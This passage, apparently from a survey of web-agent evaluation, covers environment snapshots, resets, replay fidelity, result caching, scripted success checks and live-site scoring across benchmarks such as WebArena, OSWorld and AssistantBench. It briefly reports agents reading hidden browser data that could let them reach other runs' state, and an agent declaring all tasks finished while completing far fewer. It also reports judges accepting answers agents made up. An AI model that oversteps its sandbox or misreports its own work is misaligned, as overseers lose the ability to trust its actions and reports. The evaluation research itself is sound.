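| Missing from the snapshot | Possible effect on the next London run |
|---|---|
| Database records | The old booking remains, so the dates are taken |
| Uploaded files | A message refers to a photo that no longer exists |
| Browser profile and cookies | The agent starts logged out, or sees the previous agent's searches |
| Clock | "12 to 14 December" refers to a different year |
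| Position in the random-number sequence | Recommended flats appear in a different order |
| Running jobs | The site was holding the flat while a user paid, and the job that should release it is gone |

Saving the random seed is enough to restore the start of a run, but a snapshot taken partway through must save the generator's current state. With a seed of 7, the toy generator that set the prices of four flats produced 6, 1, 8 and 11. A snapshot taken after two draws must record that the generator has reached 1, so that the restored site draws 8 next. If the snapshot records only the seed, the site draws 6 again.

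A snapshot is complete if the restored environment would return the same pages as the original for every possible sequence of later actions, but testers can try only a few. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which describes a way to train agents from intermediate points in a run, compares observations and task results before and after restoring. It acknowledges that a match doesn't prove the two states are equal.

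### How much to save

| Kind of snapshot | What it saves | What it usually misses | Time and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser storage | Values saved by page scripts, plus cookies if the tester includes them | Servers and half-filled forms | Almost instant and very small |
| Database dump | The site's records | Uploaded files, separate search indexes, the browser, running jobs | Grows with the database |
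| Container image | The site's program, database and other files | The memory of running programs | Seconds to a minute to restart |
| Container checkpoint | Files, running programs and their memory | Connections to outside servers | Often seconds, plus space for the memory |
| Virtual machine snapshot | A whole computer's disk and, optionally, its memory | Anything outside that computer | Usually the slowest to copy and the largest |

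It is often enough to save only the part of the system that holds a site's state, which is browser storage for REAL's sites and a database file for WebHarbor's. To reset a WebArena site, a tester deletes its container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute according to Zhou and colleagues. The agent's browser runs outside that container, so WebArena separately loads a saved cookie that logs the user in. A benchmark that covers several platforms may need several methods. *OS-Omni* restores virtual machines for Linux and Windows, clones them for macOS and resets an emulator for Android.

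These resets return to the start of a task. Some training methods also return to the middle of a run to try a different click, so the snapshot must include the browser's memory, which holds the open page and its script variables. Unix's fork operation quickly copies a running process, but as *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out, it copies only one of the process's threads, and a browser uses many. CRIU, a Linux tool, can save a group of processes with all their threads. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* uses it to save browser memory between an agent's actions. Restoring closes network connections, so each restored copy has to reconnect.

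*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes to copy a workspace on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. With 16 copies running at once, copying took more than 50 seconds with CRIU and about 10 seconds with the paper's own system, in which copies share memory until one of them changes it. In tests with agents, the system made each copy up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU and up to 4.9 times as fast as copying a virtual machine. Whole tasks ran up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU and up to 1.9 times as fast as with virtual machines, a smaller gain because they also include time spent waiting for the model. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports restoring a process in a few milliseconds by keeping frozen copies ready, which takes up memory.

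Restoring a full copy of the computer doesn't undo what an agent did on other systems. Huang and colleagues say their system doesn't roll back a sent email or an online payment. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that also cover remote services, but its system can keep two branches of a run separate on a remote service only if the service supports this.

### OSWorld and live websites

OSWorld runs each desktop task in a virtual machine. *OSWorld* (2024) describes three stages of setup: the machine reverts to its snapshot, the setup program copies in any files the task needs, and the program may then run further commands, such as turning to page five of a presentation. *AgentHijack* (2026), which builds on OSWorld, gives opening github.com as an example of such a command. Reverting to the snapshot restores the browser but has no effect on GitHub's servers.

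Restoring a browser can even reconnect it to data left by an earlier run. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark of 416 computer tasks, loads a snapshot before each task. In one task, the agent must add an item to a cart on the live site of the sports retailer Decathlon, and a program then opens the cart page and reads its contents. If the snapshot already contained the cookie that identifies the cart, restoring it would give the next agent the same cart with the previous agent's item still inside, and the check could pass an agent that added nothing.

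XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. Revising a benchmark can repair tasks that website changes have broken, but the sites can change again. For *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the lab built or installed 31 self-hosted sites to avoid shifting layouts, bot defences and account histories that nobody can reproduce. They include TravelHub, which imitates Booking.com. The lab renamed most of the imitations, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't then go to the real Gmail by mistake.

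Before each run, a setup program loads a site's starting state from a JSON file. After the run, the check reads the final state and any uploaded files, and a reset can delete both. Agents can still search the open web, so that part of the environment remains live. Tasks that need only the self-hosted sites are mostly protected, although an agent may still look something up and find a different answer than an earlier agent did.

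Each release from the lab also uses fixed versions of the tasks, websites, test program and virtual machine images. The lab publishes corrections as a new release and advises testers to compare scores only within the same release.

### When one run changes the next task

When tasks share a site, one task can change the state that another depends on. Suppose task A is to book a flat in London, and task B is to report how many upcoming trips the user has. The reference answer for B is two. If an agent completes A and then B without a reset, it will correctly answer three and be marked wrong.

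Contamination of this kind hurts good agents most, because an agent that fails to book the flat leaves B intact. Let *a* be an agent's success rate on A and *b* its success rate on B from a clean start. If A comes first and every completed booking makes B fail, the average score is

score = [a + (1 − a) × b] / 2

Suppose that completing task A makes task B impossible, and that two agents each complete B 80% of the time from a clean start. One completes A 90% of the time and the other 30%. With a reset between tasks, they average 85% and 55% across the two tasks. Without one, they average 49% and 43%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to six. Running B before A would restore the original scores, so without a reset an agent's result depends on the order of the tasks. If the tasks run in parallel on one site, the result depends on which finishes first.

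BrowserGym addresses this for WebArena with a dependency graph, which lists the tasks that have to finish before others may start. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that this limits testers to two to four WebArena tasks at a time, compared with up to 20 on a laptop without such limits. Their software also tests agents one after another and resets the sites between them. But a graph can only allow for changes that its writers expect. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, for example, it may spoil a task that the graph treats as independent.

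Resetting before every task is safer but slower. For WebArena's 812 tasks on a single copy of the sites, five-second resets would add a little over an hour, and one-minute resets about 13.5 hours. Zhou and colleagues suggest skipping the reset for tasks that only ask for information. An agent can still change something by accident during such a task, so it is better to decide whether to reset based on what the agent did.

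Testers can avoid both the waiting and the ordering by giving each run its own state. *OSWorld 2.0* does this on a shared site by storing each run's data under a `user_id` cookie, which takes fewer resources than starting a separate server for every run. The runs stay separate only if agents don't change the cookie. The lab reviewed 108 runs each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that each model had read hidden browser data in 14 of its runs. An agent that also changed its cookie could gain access to another run's data. A separate container for each run would prevent this but use more memory.

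### Comparing a repeated run with the original

Testers can check how well they have restored an environment by repeating a recorded run in it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, did this with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, phone and music services. They took all 71 failed runs from a published set of 147 by a GPT-4o agent. For each run, they started a fresh copy of AppWorld and executed the agent's recorded code without calling the model again, so any difference from the original had to come from the environment.

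Each run was repeated under two settings. One set the random seed once at the start, and the other set it again before every step. Under the strictest comparison, a repeated run had to match the original twice in all its printed output, its database changes and the benchmark's verdict, including the number of tests passed.

| What has to match | Seed set once | Seed set before every step |
|---|---|---|
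| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the 26-run gap in the first row came from text about when a login token expires. AppWorld chooses the expiry time partly at random, so a different position in the random-number sequence produces a different time. All 41 runs with at most one login matched, whether the seed was set once or before every step. Of the 30 runs with more logins, one matched when the seed was set once, and 27 matched when it was set before every step.

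With the seed set once, 25 runs had stopped at a mismatch in this text. When Liu and Lu let them continue, 24 produced the same database changes and verdict as the original runs, and one was too slow to finish. With the seed set before every step, two more runs matched once differences in the wording of error messages no longer counted. In the remaining four runs, the phone app's database differed, including its stored password-reset codes, but their verdicts still agreed because the tests didn't depend on those differences.

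A tester who needs only the final verdict could ignore the expiry text, but a live agent reads it and might log in again if a token seems about to expire. The recorded code couldn't react this way, so the study doesn't show that an agent would have reached the same result.

Even the strictest comparison missed some differences. One run with 20 logins matched under both settings, although it received 20 different tokens under one and the same token every time under the other, and it had printed only the first. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest token and tried to save playlist data with the first. The save worked when the tokens were different but failed when they were the same, because logging out had cancelled the token. AppWorld kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing databases couldn't reveal the problem. The study covers one old version of AppWorld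 and one agent's failures, so match rates elsewhere could be quite different.

### Reusing results after the same actions

Repeating actions to rebuild a state takes time, and caching their results could save much of it. But the correct result of an action can change during a run. A search for available flats should return the London flat before the agent books it but not afterwards. A cache that matches results only by the search request, as a traffic replay does, may return the wrong list.

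Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *TVCACHE*, describe a system for training agents that reuses a result only when the agent has taken exactly the same earlier actions from the same start. In a deterministic environment, the state after *n* actions depends only on the starting state and those actions:

sₙ = F(s₀, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Two runs with the same sequence are therefore in the same state, and the same next action must give the same result. In the flat example, the search after the booking follows a different sequence, so the system doesn't reuse the earlier list.

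If only the beginning of a sequence matches, the system looks for a snapshot at the last matching action and executes the rest from there. Without a snapshot at that point, it repeats the whole sequence in a new environment. It saves a snapshot only if executing the action takes longer than saving and restoring the state. For terminal tasks, a snapshot includes the container's files, environment variables and working directory.

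The average share of actions with a reusable result ranged from 14% on medium-difficulty terminal tasks to 64% on questions about videos. In the best case, the median time per action fell from 18.7 to 2.7 seconds. None of these tests used websites. Agents that click on screen coordinates may benefit less, because two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same pixel.

The rule also misses some valid chances for reuse, because different sequences can lead to the same state, as when an agent reads the descriptions of two flats in either order. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues therefore let developers label actions that change nothing, and the system ignores these when it compares sequences. It treats every unlabelled action as changing the state. Such labels are risky on a website, where opening an email can mark it as read and a search can use up a random number.

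Stored results can also preserve temporary faults, so if a server fails briefly during one run, later runs that take the same actions may receive the same error even after the server has recovered. A tester who wants to measure how much results vary between runs should therefore execute every action in every run.

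## Checking the outcome with a program

Resetting an environment gives every agent the same starting state, but the tester still has to determine what each agent achieved. A programmatic success check compares evidence from the run, such as the agent's reply, the last page or a database record, with what the task requires. The program always returns the same verdict for the same evidence, so running it again won't expose its mistakes.

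### Seven checks for one booking

The London task requires a booking from 12 to 14 December and a message to the landlord that mentions the earlier stay. The table shows seven simple checks on the booking.

| Check | What it looks for | A run it would wrongly pass | A run it would wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | "Booked" in the agent's reply | The agent replies "I booked the flat" but never pressed the last button | The agent books the flat and replies "Your stay is confirmed" |
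| Final URL | The address of a confirmation page | The agent booked the wrong dates | The agent books correctly, then opens the message thread as instructed |
| Page-element query | "12–14 December" on the last page | The dates appear in a form the agent never submitted | The page shows "Dec 12–14" |
| Database query | A booking with the right user, flat and dates | The agent also cancelled the user's trip to Paris | The site stores times in another time zone, so the stay seems to start on 11 December |
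| State diff | Changes that match an expected list | The list omits a requirement, such as the message | The site also saved the agent's search history |
| Recorded network request | A booking request with the right flat and dates | The agent cancelled the booking a minute later | The agent booked without using the browser |
| Typed interface events | Log entries for choosing the flat and dates and for confirming | The agent chose the right dates, changed them, and confirmed the wrong ones | A button works but doesn't write its log entry |

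The database query and the state diff read the booking itself, so they come closest to the ground truth. The other five checks rely on evidence that usually accompanies a booking. A text match still suits tasks that only ask for a fact, because the agent's reply is itself the outcome being checked.

The message is harder to check than the booking because an agent can word it in many ways. A program can confirm that one new message went to the right landlord. If it also searches for the word "stayed", it wrongly rejects "I was your guest in March" and wrongly accepts "I have never stayed in London before". Testers often use a model judge to check this kind of wording.

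### WebArena Verified

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds of check WebArena originally used. One searches the reply for expected text, one compares the final URL, and one runs a program that inspects the resulting state of the site. In *WebArena Verified* (2025), El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues kept WebArena's sites but audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checks that didn't fit them.

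WebArena-Verified also replaces substring matching, which looks for the expected answer anywhere in the reply. If the right answer is 12 orders, a substring match accepts "112 orders". In WebArena-Verified, an agent returns its answer as structured data, and the check compares each value according to its type. In one example from *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a guide to the release by the software company ServiceNow, an agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. One agent wrote "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The check converted these to full month names and the counts to numbers, and found that everything matched. It has similar rules for dates, currencies, URLs and coordinates.

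The agent must also state what kind of task it performed (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page) and how the task ended. This catches an agent that opens the right page but never reports the information there. The original check passed such runs because it tested only the page. If a task can't be done, the agent must give a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of the general "N/A" that WebArena accepted.

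To check navigation and changes to a site, the program reads the URL and method of each request, and the server's response code, from a HAR file of the browser's traffic. For example, it confirms that an agent opened its to-do list on the code-hosting site by looking for a request to `/dashboard/todos`. The check doesn't depend on page elements, so a new layout won't break it. It also doesn't need a running site, so testers can correct a faulty check and rescore old runs. ServiceNow stores separate checksums of the checking code and task data with every result, so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same version.

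A response code is weaker evidence than a database record. Many servers redirect the browser to a new page (code 302) after accepting a form, and a check can rely on that if the site always does this. But a booking site might return the ordinary success code, 200, with a notice that the flat is no longer available, and a check that reads only the code would pass the failed booking.

*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives on one baseline agent. If that is a relative reduction, about 89% of the agent's false negatives remained. The paper also defines "WebArena Verified Hard", a subset of 137 difficult tasks that reduces the resources needed for evaluation by 83%. The public release, described in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), uses the same name for a subset of 258 tasks, which would save about 68% if resource use depends only on the number of tasks. A score on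 "WebArena Verified Hard" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which subset it covers.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, gives that model a score of 67.3% on WebArena-Verified. The *NorthCUA Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives 73.9% for the Pro model in a family of computer-use agents. Pro completed 600 of the 812 tasks in a single evaluation, so the sampling error alone is about three points either way. It did slightly better on tasks that ask for information (75.4%) than on those that change a site (73.3%) or only require reaching a page (71.7%). Other teams score fewer tasks, such as the 789 that Kim and colleagues used because of the missing Wikipedia data.

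### Agents that bypass the browser

Chow and colleagues object that requiring a browser request excludes agents that work through an API, which lets programs exchange data with a site directly. Their agent, Baya, writes a complete Python program before it sees any live page, so that text planted on a page can't add new instructions. The program then calls prepared operations, many of which use the sites' APIs. When Baya creates a forum post this way, the post appears on the forum, but the benchmark's browser never sends the form that WebArena Verified requires, so the check marks the completed task as failed.

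Chow and colleagues therefore combined the revised instructions with WebArena's older checks of replies and site state. For tasks that had required a particular final URL, they opened the page, found something that appeared only there, and asked the agent to report it. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, averaged over three models, and a comparison agent that used only the browser completed 55.1%. The browser agent had an extra way to pass, through WebArena Verified's own network check.

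Baya's 77.8% isn't comparable with NorthCUA's 73.9%, because the checks and the tasks differ. Chow and colleagues left out tasks that span several sites. They also removed 42 of 623 single-site tasks (almost 7%) as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably, even though the set had already been fully audited once.

Their objection is strongest if a benchmark is meant to measure whether the user gets the right result. If it is meant to measure skill with a browser, it is reasonable to fail an agent that uses an API instead. Either kind of agent could pass a check of the site's own records, and the tester could then report browser and API agents separately.

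Scripts that check desktop tasks also mark some successful runs as failures. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers reviewed runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified. One found 37 successful runs that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failures, the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. In some of these runs, the agent had typed commands in a terminal instead of using the graphical interface. The researchers also reviewed every run the scripts had passed and found no false positives.

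### State diffs and unwanted changes

A state diff lists everything that changed between the start and the end of a run. For REAL's sites, the test program computes it from browser storage. When an agent finishes, it opens the address `/submit`, which saves the final storage and the agent's reply. A tester can also open `/finish` at any point to see what has changed so far. For the London task, a simplified diff might look like this:

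```
added     booking   flat 27, 12 December to 14 December
added     message   to the landlord of flat 27
changed   searches  "London" added
```

Garg and colleagues write a list of assertions for each task, such as which flat should be booked and for which dates, and a run passes only if every assertion matches exactly. For tasks that ask for information, a language model grades the reply against written criteria. If a task combines the two, the run has to pass both checks. Of the 112 tasks, 63 also have separately scored parts, which would show, for example, that an agent had booked the flat but sent no message.

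An assertion that the right booking exists says nothing about damage elsewhere. Let *D* be the set of all changes in the diff, *R* the changes the task requires, and *A* the harmless changes the tester allows. A check that also rules out unwanted changes passes a run only if

R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ A

The left half means that every required change happened, and the right half means that no other changes happened except allowed ones. An agent that books the flat but also cancels the user's trip to Paris satisfies the left half but not the right. Under REAL's rule, this run would fail only if an assertion covered the cancelled trip.

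If *A* leaves out search history, correct runs fail, but if it allows any change to the user's trips, the check misses the cancelled trip to Paris. A tester can find many of the harmless changes by completing the task in several ways and looking at what else appears in the diff.

A diff also misses anything the agent did and then undid. Suppose the agent books the wrong flat, cancels it and books the right one. If the site deletes cancelled bookings, the diff shows only the correct booking, although on the real site the user might have paid a cancellation fee. A network recording would still contain the extra requests.

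On a site with a database, the check can query the records directly. VeriEnv (Chae and colleagues) does this with query functions that a coding agent writes for each site, so training doesn't depend on a model judge. A query can also compute the correct answer when the run ends. For example, if the task is to report the number of upcoming trips, the check can count them in the current database, so the answer remains correct after the starting data changes. However, if the coding agent misunderstands how the real site counts nights, it may build the same error into both its version of the site and the check, which will then pass runs that the real site would have treated differently.

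### Events written by the page

A check can read a log that the site writes as the agent works, instead of inspecting the result. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) has six imitation sites in Russian for shopping, books, groceries, trains, hotels and documents. When a user or an agent does something meaningful, such as choosing a city or adding an item to the basket, the page records a typed event with a name and a set of values. The checks use 19 event types. The 152 tasks have 521 conditions, or about 3.4 each.

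In one task, the agent must find hotels in Zurich from 15 to 20 September for two guests. The log must contain five events: the city, the arrival date, the departure date, one room with two guests, and the move to the search results. A calendar and a typed date field produce the same event, so the check doesn't depend on how the page looks. If a task's dates have passed, the software moves the dates in both the instruction and the conditions forward by the same amount.

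The Event-Match Score for a task with *k* conditions is

EMS = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

where cⱼ is 1 if condition *j* holds and 0 if it doesn't. One missed condition makes the whole score 0. An agent that buys the right train ticket at the wrong tariff meets six of seven conditions and still fails. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all tasks.

Most conditions hold if a matching event appears anywhere in the log, which is too lenient when an agent can change its choice. In the London task, the agent could select 12–14 December, switch to 13–15 December and then book. The log would still contain the correct dates, and the run would pass unless the booking event also had to include them. Emelyanov and colleagues avoid this for quantities by using the last relevant event, so an agent that adds two items to the basket and then a third fails a task that requires two. Their conditions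 normally can't require events to happen in order, such as booking before sending the message. Emelyanov and colleagues also haven't tested whether an agent could deliberately trigger the right events without doing the task.

The log shows how unreliable an agent's own report can be. GPT-5.6 Luna, connected to the browser through a program called OpenManus, declared all 152 tasks finished but met the conditions on only 59%. Through another program, OpenHands, the same model declared 64% finished and met the conditions on 63%. Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenHands made the opposite error, giving no completion signal on 18 of the 87 tasks it completed successfully. Scoring by the completion signal would therefore overrate some combinations of model and software and underrate others. Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenManus had the highest Event-Match Score, 82.2%, though each combination went through the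 tasks only once.

### How often scripted checks are wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 from the recorded actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 results (15.3%) didn't reflect a failure by the agent.

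| Benchmark | What its check reads | Failures reviewed | Successes the check had rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final files and application state | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Reply, URL and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Reply, URL, page state and images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business application | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Reply, compared with a stored answer | 23 | 0 | 5 |

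In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the text-matching check rejected the list. AssistantBench tasks broke because search engines on the live web failed or showed a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

WorkArena's record-based check had no detected errors, which fits the argument for reading records directly, but with only 24 runs the true error rate could still be around 12%. The overall figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the judge. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found only 8 of the 14 rejected successes it had found with them, so an audit based on text logs alone would probably miss many errors.

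The 16 rejected successes make up 10.7% of the reviewed failures. This is different from the false negative rate *b*, which is the share of *successful* runs that the check fails. If *w* is the share of failures that were really successes, *q* is the observed score, and every pass is correct, then

b = w(1 − q) / [q + w(1 − q)]

When *w* is 10.7%, the false negative rate is about 7% for an agent that scores 60% and 30% for one that scores 20%. The rate is higher for the second agent because many more of its runs are marked as failures, some of them wrongly, and fewer are marked as successes.

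A review of a whole benchmark gives *b* more directly. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a smaller version of WebArena under four conditions. The agent had a memory aid that recorded the effect of each action in all four conditions, and written guidance on how to carry out the task in two. People then reviewed every run that the original check had marked as a failure. They changed a verdict only if the site's state, the screenshots or the reply showed that the agent had met the requirements.

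| Condition | Passed by the original check | Passed after review | Successes the check had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps with guidance | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps with guidance | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

The review raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Common causes of the increase were answers in an unexpected format, changes to a site that the check had missed, and agents that finished the task but ended the run in the wrong way.

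The errors also affected comparisons between conditions. In the original check, the agent without guidance completed six fewer tasks with 25 steps than with 15, but after review the difference was one task. At 15 steps, guidance seemed to make no difference in the original check, but after review the agent had three more successes with it. That gain could easily be due to chance, as could the gain of six at 25 steps. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

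As Gan and colleagues note, AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web agent runs with human verdicts, had already shown that rule-based checks can understate success. It also supplied 93 of the runs in Dong and colleagues' audit. But its human verdicts may sometimes be too generous. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 of the runs that people had marked as successful and judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. If errors like this are common, some of the rule-based checks' apparent mistakes were correct verdicts.

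### Using a check with a different starting state

A check can be right for one starting state and wrong for another. Suppose the account in the London task starts with its last suitable stay in flat 27, and the check requires a booking for flat 27. If the tester changes the account's history so that the last suitable stay was in flat 31, the check will reject the right booking, even though the instruction is the same. A better check would work out the right flat from the user's earlier stays in the starting state.

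*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often checks written by language models have this fault. It used 48 tasks on copies of four services, including the issue tracker Linear, the messaging service Slack and the file store Box. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote two checks per task, for a total of 96 per model. Each check could read the state before and after a run. Ning and colleagues then changed the starting data while keeping the instruction and the check fixed.

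Changes to unrelated data had no effect on the verdicts. The data was then changed in ways that altered the correct outcome, and each check was tested on several correct and incorrect results. One incorrect result repeated a decision that was right for the original data but wrong for the changed data.

| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Checks with no errors on the original state | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
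| Of those, checks with no errors on the changed state | 82 | 78 |
| New checks written for the changed state, with no errors | 82 of 96 | 86 of 96 |

After the change, 6% to 8% of the checks that had worked perfectly made at least one error. Writing new checks for the changed state didn't help Flash, which had 82 checks without errors in both the old and new sets. Pro did better with new checks, 86 of which had no errors, compared with 79 of its old ones (the 78 in the table and one that had made errors on the original state). Many of the faults therefore came from writing the check itself, and a tester who only looks for remembered answers will miss them.

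In one Linear task, the agent has to assign the item Plot B3 to a user named Rashida and leave its status unchanged. One of Pro's checks hard-coded the item's original status, "Active", as the required final value. When the starting status became "Dormant", this check rejected agents that correctly left it alone and accepted a result in which it had changed to "Active". Pro's other check compared the status before and after the run and made no errors. This kind of comparison also detects unwanted changes, provided it covers everything that should stay the same.

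Even a varied set of tests can miss a fault. In a Box task that involved collecting certain data files, one check classified all 12 standard results correctly but then accepted a result with one of nine required files missing, because it didn't examine a nested part of that file. Only the repeated earlier decision exposed the error.

Ning and colleagues also used checks during a run to decide whether an agent could hand over its work or had to continue. They tested 44 pairings of an agent's run with a check, each from two saved points. The agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of the 33 pairings where the check had made no errors on the relevant test results, and in one of the 11 where it had. In some runs, a false rejection sent the agent back to a task it had already finished, and the agent then spoiled a correct result. Sending every agent a neutral message to continue, without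 any check, produced more correct deliveries than using the checks.

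## Scoring runs on live websites

When an agent works on the real Airbnb site, the tester can't reset the site or query its database. The tester has to score the run from the agent's answer, the pages it visited and a recording of the run. Scoring methods that use this evidence differ in which changes to the site they can tolerate.

| Method | New prices or stock | Redesign | Removed feature or blocked site |
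|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a fixed answer | Works only if the answer doesn't depend on them | Works while the fact stays online | Fails unless another site has the fact |
| Required waypoints | Usually works | Works if the page addresses stay the same | Fails |
| Human review | Works if the recording shows the relevant values | Works | A reviewer can often see that the task was impossible |
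| Model judge | As for human review, with more errors | Works | Depends on the judge's instructions |

### Questions with lasting answers

*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) avoids most drift through its choice of questions. The researchers collected 214 time-consuming questions from 53 people, with answers spread over 258 websites. They kept only questions with a short answer that was unlikely to change soon, and sometimes added a date to make sure. One question is which Vanguard fund had the highest percentage increase between 2013 and 2023. An agent may use any site that has the answer, so a redesign of one site need not stop it from finding the answer.

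A program compares the reply with the stored answer and gives partial credit. For text, the credit depends on how many words the two share. For a stored number *A* and a reply *A′*, it is

score = max{0, 1 − log₁₀[max(A, A′) / min(A, A′)]}

If the stored monthly fee for a daycare centre is $100 but the fee has since risen to $110, an agent that reports the new fee still scores 0.96, so small price changes barely lower the score. The formula also gives substantial credit to wrong answers, such as 0.70 for a reply of $200. The best system built on GPT-4 Turbo averaged 25.2%, but only 9.9% of its answers matched exactly.

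Yoran and colleagues judged that the answers to 43.5% of the benchmark's questions could never change, because the questions contain a date, and that the answers to another 15.4% were very unlikely to change within a few years. The answers to the other 41.1%, which include details of local businesses, were unlikely to change within one year. The benchmark came out in July 2024, so anyone who uses it now should check this last group of answers again.

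Another weakness of lasting answers is that a model may already know them. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2% without any access to the web. SeeAct, a web agent built on the same model, scored 4.1%, mainly because it answered only 15.5% of the questions. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can browse. Yoran and colleagues also had to leave out common requests whose answers change, such as whether any Billy Joel tickets were available for under $100.

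### Required waypoints

A tester can instead check whether the agent completed the steps that every successful route must include. Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) call these steps key nodes in *WebCanvas*. For the task "Find top-rated upcoming adventure movies on Rotten Tomatoes", an agent may start from the home page or a search engine and choose the genre before or after the sort order. But it has to reach the page of upcoming films, select adventure and sort the list, so the task has three key nodes.

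Pan and colleagues used this method to build Mind2Web-Live, which has 542 tasks adapted from Mind2Web and 2,439 key nodes. A program tests each node by checking the page's URL, the element the agent used or the value it entered. Some nodes require an exact match, some require only a certain word, and others use a language model to compare meanings. An agent completes a task only if it reaches every node.

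URLs are the preferred evidence because they often survive a redesign. If choosing a genre adds `genre=adventure` to the address, the check still works after the site replaces its menu with buttons. It fails if the site renames the parameter or stops putting filters in the address. To find such failures, Pan and colleagues regularly replay the recorded human route on the live site, and a person repairs whatever no longer works. They repaired 18 tasks in three months, and each repair took about half as much human work as the original annotation. At that rate, about 13% of the tasks would need repair each year, close to the 12% of Mind2Web tasks they found had expired after one year.

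Reaching the nodes doesn't always prove that the agent finished the task. An agent could select the adventure filter, collect the point for that node, and then clear the filter by mistake. Checking only the end of the run would be even less reliable, because Pan and colleagues found that reaching the last node was enough to establish success in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. They also dropped 142 of the 780 Mind2Web tasks they considered because the instructions were ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define.

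### Human review and a second look at WebVoyager

A human reviewer can accept a run in which the agent takes an unexpected route, a price has changed or a page looks different from last month's. Reviewers still need a complete recording of the run and clear rules, or they will disagree about what counts as success. If the task is to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing, one reviewer may pass an agent that runs the search, while another may expect it to name a paper.

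Emergence WebVoyager, the revised version of WebVoyager that Akkil and colleagues published in March 2026, is meant to settle such questions in advance. Each of its 535 tasks has written guidelines that list the acceptable answers and the required interactions. The instructions name the website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. The benchmark also includes the rules on relative dates, CAPTCHAs and repeated runs described earlier. Akkil and colleagues recommend using a US IP address and recording a video of every run.

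Reviewers agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, which leaves about 22 disagreements in a full set of 535 runs. OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in early 2025, completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original WebVoyager.

The two evaluations used different tasks, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure how far OpenAI's figure was inflated. OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks. Akkil and colleagues estimated that about 15% of the original tasks, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, hardly tested browsing, and they replaced tasks like these with harder ones. Even if Operator had passed all of those easy tasks and failed every replacement, its score would have fallen from 87% to 72%, still above 68.6%. Harder tasks therefore probably don't explain the whole gap. The rest could come from stricter rules, changes to the websites or errors in the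 original scoring.

Akkil and colleagues want the benchmark's maintainers to remove any task that becomes impossible and recalculate every earlier score. This would keep old and new results comparable, but it requires every developer to publish results for individual tasks. Few of the teams that reported WebVoyager scores did so.

### Online-Mind2Web and its model judge

Human review is slow, so most developers rely on a model judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task. WebVoyager's judge receives the agent's screenshots and its final answer. Xue and colleagues found that this judge often accepted answers the agent had made up. Another judge used only the last screenshot, so it missed what had happened earlier.

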